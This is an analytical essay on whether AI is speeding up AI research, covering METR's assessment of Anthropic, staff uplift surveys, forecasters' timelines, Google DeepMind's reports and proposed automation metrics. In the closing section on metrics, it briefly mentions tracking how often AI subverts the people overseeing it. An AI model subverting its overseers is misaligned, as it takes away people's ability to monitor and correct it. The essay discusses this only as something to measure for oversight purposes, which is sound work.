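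They accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth is still real unless the bias has also grown a lot. That holds if people always exaggerate the gain (the amount above 1) by the same proportion, but not if they exaggerate the whole factor. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 1.25 and 4 by that gives 0.83 and 2.7. AI would then have been slowing staff down at the start, and there would be no doubling time to calculate. The two surveys also covered different groups, since the 1.25 comes from some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code.

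AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates before because of assumptions about early uplift. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed smaller speedups before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates about a year and a half earlier, mostly because agents were completing longer tasks sooner than expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, although both used the same model.

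### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a different kind of evidence, from an 11-week examination of whether AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

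METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

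That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices, such as a different way of estimating benchmark difficulty, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave a ratio of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

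METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Readers can't check that claim, because Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

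The 80% applies to the extra progress, not to all progress. If Anthropic is going 2 times as fast as before, the extra is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI, the company would be going 1.2 times as fast, so AI multiplies its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation for other figures gives:

| Total acceleration | AI's contribution if it caused 80% of the extra | If it caused 50% |
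|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 2.9 | 2.10 | 1.49 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason.

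*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). With other laboratories' models included, the figure in the table is 1.30, the top of Greenblatt's range. Whether METR's result is surprising therefore depends heavily on which analysis one trusts.

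Accelerating a whole company's progress 1.7-fold also requires much more than a 1.7-fold uplift for its researchers, because progress depends on computing power as well. By Greenblatt's rough formula from the previous section, the average researcher would have to become about 3.7 times as productive. That is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Greenblatt thought at the time that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely, and he explained in a piece published by Redwood Research why believing in one would radically shorten his timelines.

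Whether the number is above or below 2 matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company has told investors that it "may imminently" do so.

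In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Given a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, but it matters under a policy with a fixed threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

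Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and did so.

### Why a change over time answers a different question

A trial compares tasks with and without AI in the same months, while METR's assessment compares Anthropic before and after October 2025. The assessment uses the old trend as its counterfactual, so METR has to assume that trend would have continued.

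This assessment has the great advantage of covering a whole company and measuring progress in AI, which is what the forecasters want to predict. But anything else that changed around October 2025 could have contributed to that progress. METR looked at training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and its 80% is a judgement about what was left. Random assignment would have made that judgement unnecessary.

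AI progress has sped up before for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An analyst who compared the years before and after reasoning models were introduced could easily have attributed the difference to AI assistance.

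It also matters whether progress became faster or just jumped once. An index that rises by 29 points in a year may now be rising at 29 points a year, or it may have gained 14 points from a single breakthrough on top of the usual 15. The total would be the same after one year, but after two the index would have risen by 58 points in the first case and 44 in the second. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, but that the internal models METR included rule it out.

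The benchmarks in the index mostly have clear goals and checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on a wider range of work for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If laboratories increasingly need this kind of judgement, a doubling on the index could correspond to a smaller change in the pace of research.

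A trial and an assessment of this kind can therefore disagree without either being wrong. At a laboratory that is short of chips, AI might halve the time every programming task takes without making the laboratory's models improve any faster. Or AI might help little with the tasks in a trial but a lot with work that nobody timed, such as producing training data.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic report

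In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

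In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The headline in The News International was *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements may be compatible, because a company can release models more often without increasing how much they improve per year, and the gains he described may have come after the October data. Until the company publishes an updated index, the October statement is better evidence because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu's rests on his impression.

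It is also evidence against generalizing METR's result to the whole industry. If AI roughly doubled the pace of any lab that used it heavily, Google DeepMind should have noticed. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better or has better AI. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have another cause, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things.

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Setting f to 26% in Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. The time people spend supervising Claude would lower that figure, while Claude's speedup of work that people lead would raise it. Claude may also lead some work that nobody would have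 done without it.

Several forecasters have extrapolated this trend. Lifland and colleagues project that an AI that could replace human researchers will arrive in late 2027, and Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects nearly full automation by the end of that year. The date depends on the shape of the curve. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the two published figures reaches 99% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve like the one in Kwa's model reaches it around June 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first quarter of them.

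### Did the trials mislead forecasters?

The second trial's estimate of a 4% gain is probably far below the gain at a leading laboratory, and METR had warned that the estimate was probably too low. The assessment of Anthropic supports the view that the trials understated the trend. It doesn't show that the first trial's result was wrong, because the acceleration METR describes began months after that trial ended. Better models could speed up a laboratory in 2026 even if AI slowed down experts on million-line projects in the spring of 2025.

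The trials remain the best reason to distrust self-reports. METR (2026) cites its earlier research on this point to explain why Anthropic's small staff survey was weak evidence about risk. Forecasters have only partly adjusted, since the AI Futures Model still takes its doubling time from staff surveys. The apparent match between the assessment and the fourfold poll does not show that the staff were right, because it relies on METR's guess of 80% and on Greenblatt's uncertain formula. A total acceleration of 1.4 would imply a researcher uplift of only about 2.

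Other forecasters accept that AI speeds up researchers but expect bottlenecks to keep overall progress from becoming much faster. One of them is Ege Erdil, who took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil and Matthew Barnett for the argument that limited computing power could reduce any acceleration.

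Kwa's model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose AI automates 99% of the work, so that people concentrate on the last 1% and effective labour rises a hundredfold. Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined weight of labour and computing power. If the two weights sum to 1 and the laboratory gets no more chips, research output rises only by a factor of 1.7 to 5 (100^0.12 to 100^0.35).

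Kwa still gets early dates after also assuming that computing power keeps growing by 2.6 times a year until 2029. Under that assumption, the weight given to labour hardly affects the timing. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore about the supply of chips and how well researchers can substitute thought for experiments, and a trial of programmers can't measure either of these.

In a more directly relevant assessment, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reports. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A year without an obvious bottleneck is also compatible with Erdil's view, since a bottleneck may appear only after the easier work takes little effort.

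### Metrics for tracking the automation of research

Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track continuously. They don't expect any single one to be reliable, and hope that the weaknesses of some will show up against the strengths of others. The metrics most relevant to a forecast of research speed are:

| Metric | What a forecaster could learn | Main weakness |
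|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | What AI might soon be able to automate | Success on a test may not carry over to real work |
| Trials comparing people and AI | What AI adds under controlled conditions | They take much more effort than tests or surveys |
| Staff surveys | How quickly reported gains are changing | People misjudge their gains |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work has become the bottleneck | Someone has to record it, and it may invade privacy |
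| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Hiring also depends on money and strategy |
| Share of spending on capital instead of people | Whether chips are taking over from labour | It also changes with the price of chips |

Data on how researchers spend their time looks especially valuable, because it is the missing input in Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift. A company could start collecting it without asking anyone to give up AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build the time-tracking software.

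Some of their other metrics concern oversight, including how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and how often it subverts the people in charge of it. They recommend that companies compare automation in safety research with automation in other AI research, since safety progress is harder to measure and may be harder to speed up. For sensitive numbers, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Competitors would learn less from these reports than from each company's published figures. Anthropic had said it worried about what competitors could learn from METR's evidence.

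Epoch AI estimates that 41 core contributors to Codex produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on 8% a year later. Anyone can repeat this calculation each quarter without a company's permission. Outsiders could also repeat a fixed-task comparison like METR's pilot, testing each new model against the previous one.

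People may start to aim for standing metrics, which would make them less informative. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for the number of lines of code they write, and the line count would mean even less if it did. The share of work that Claude leads would also mean less if a regulator based a rule on it, because a company could change who counts as leading a task without changing how anyone works.
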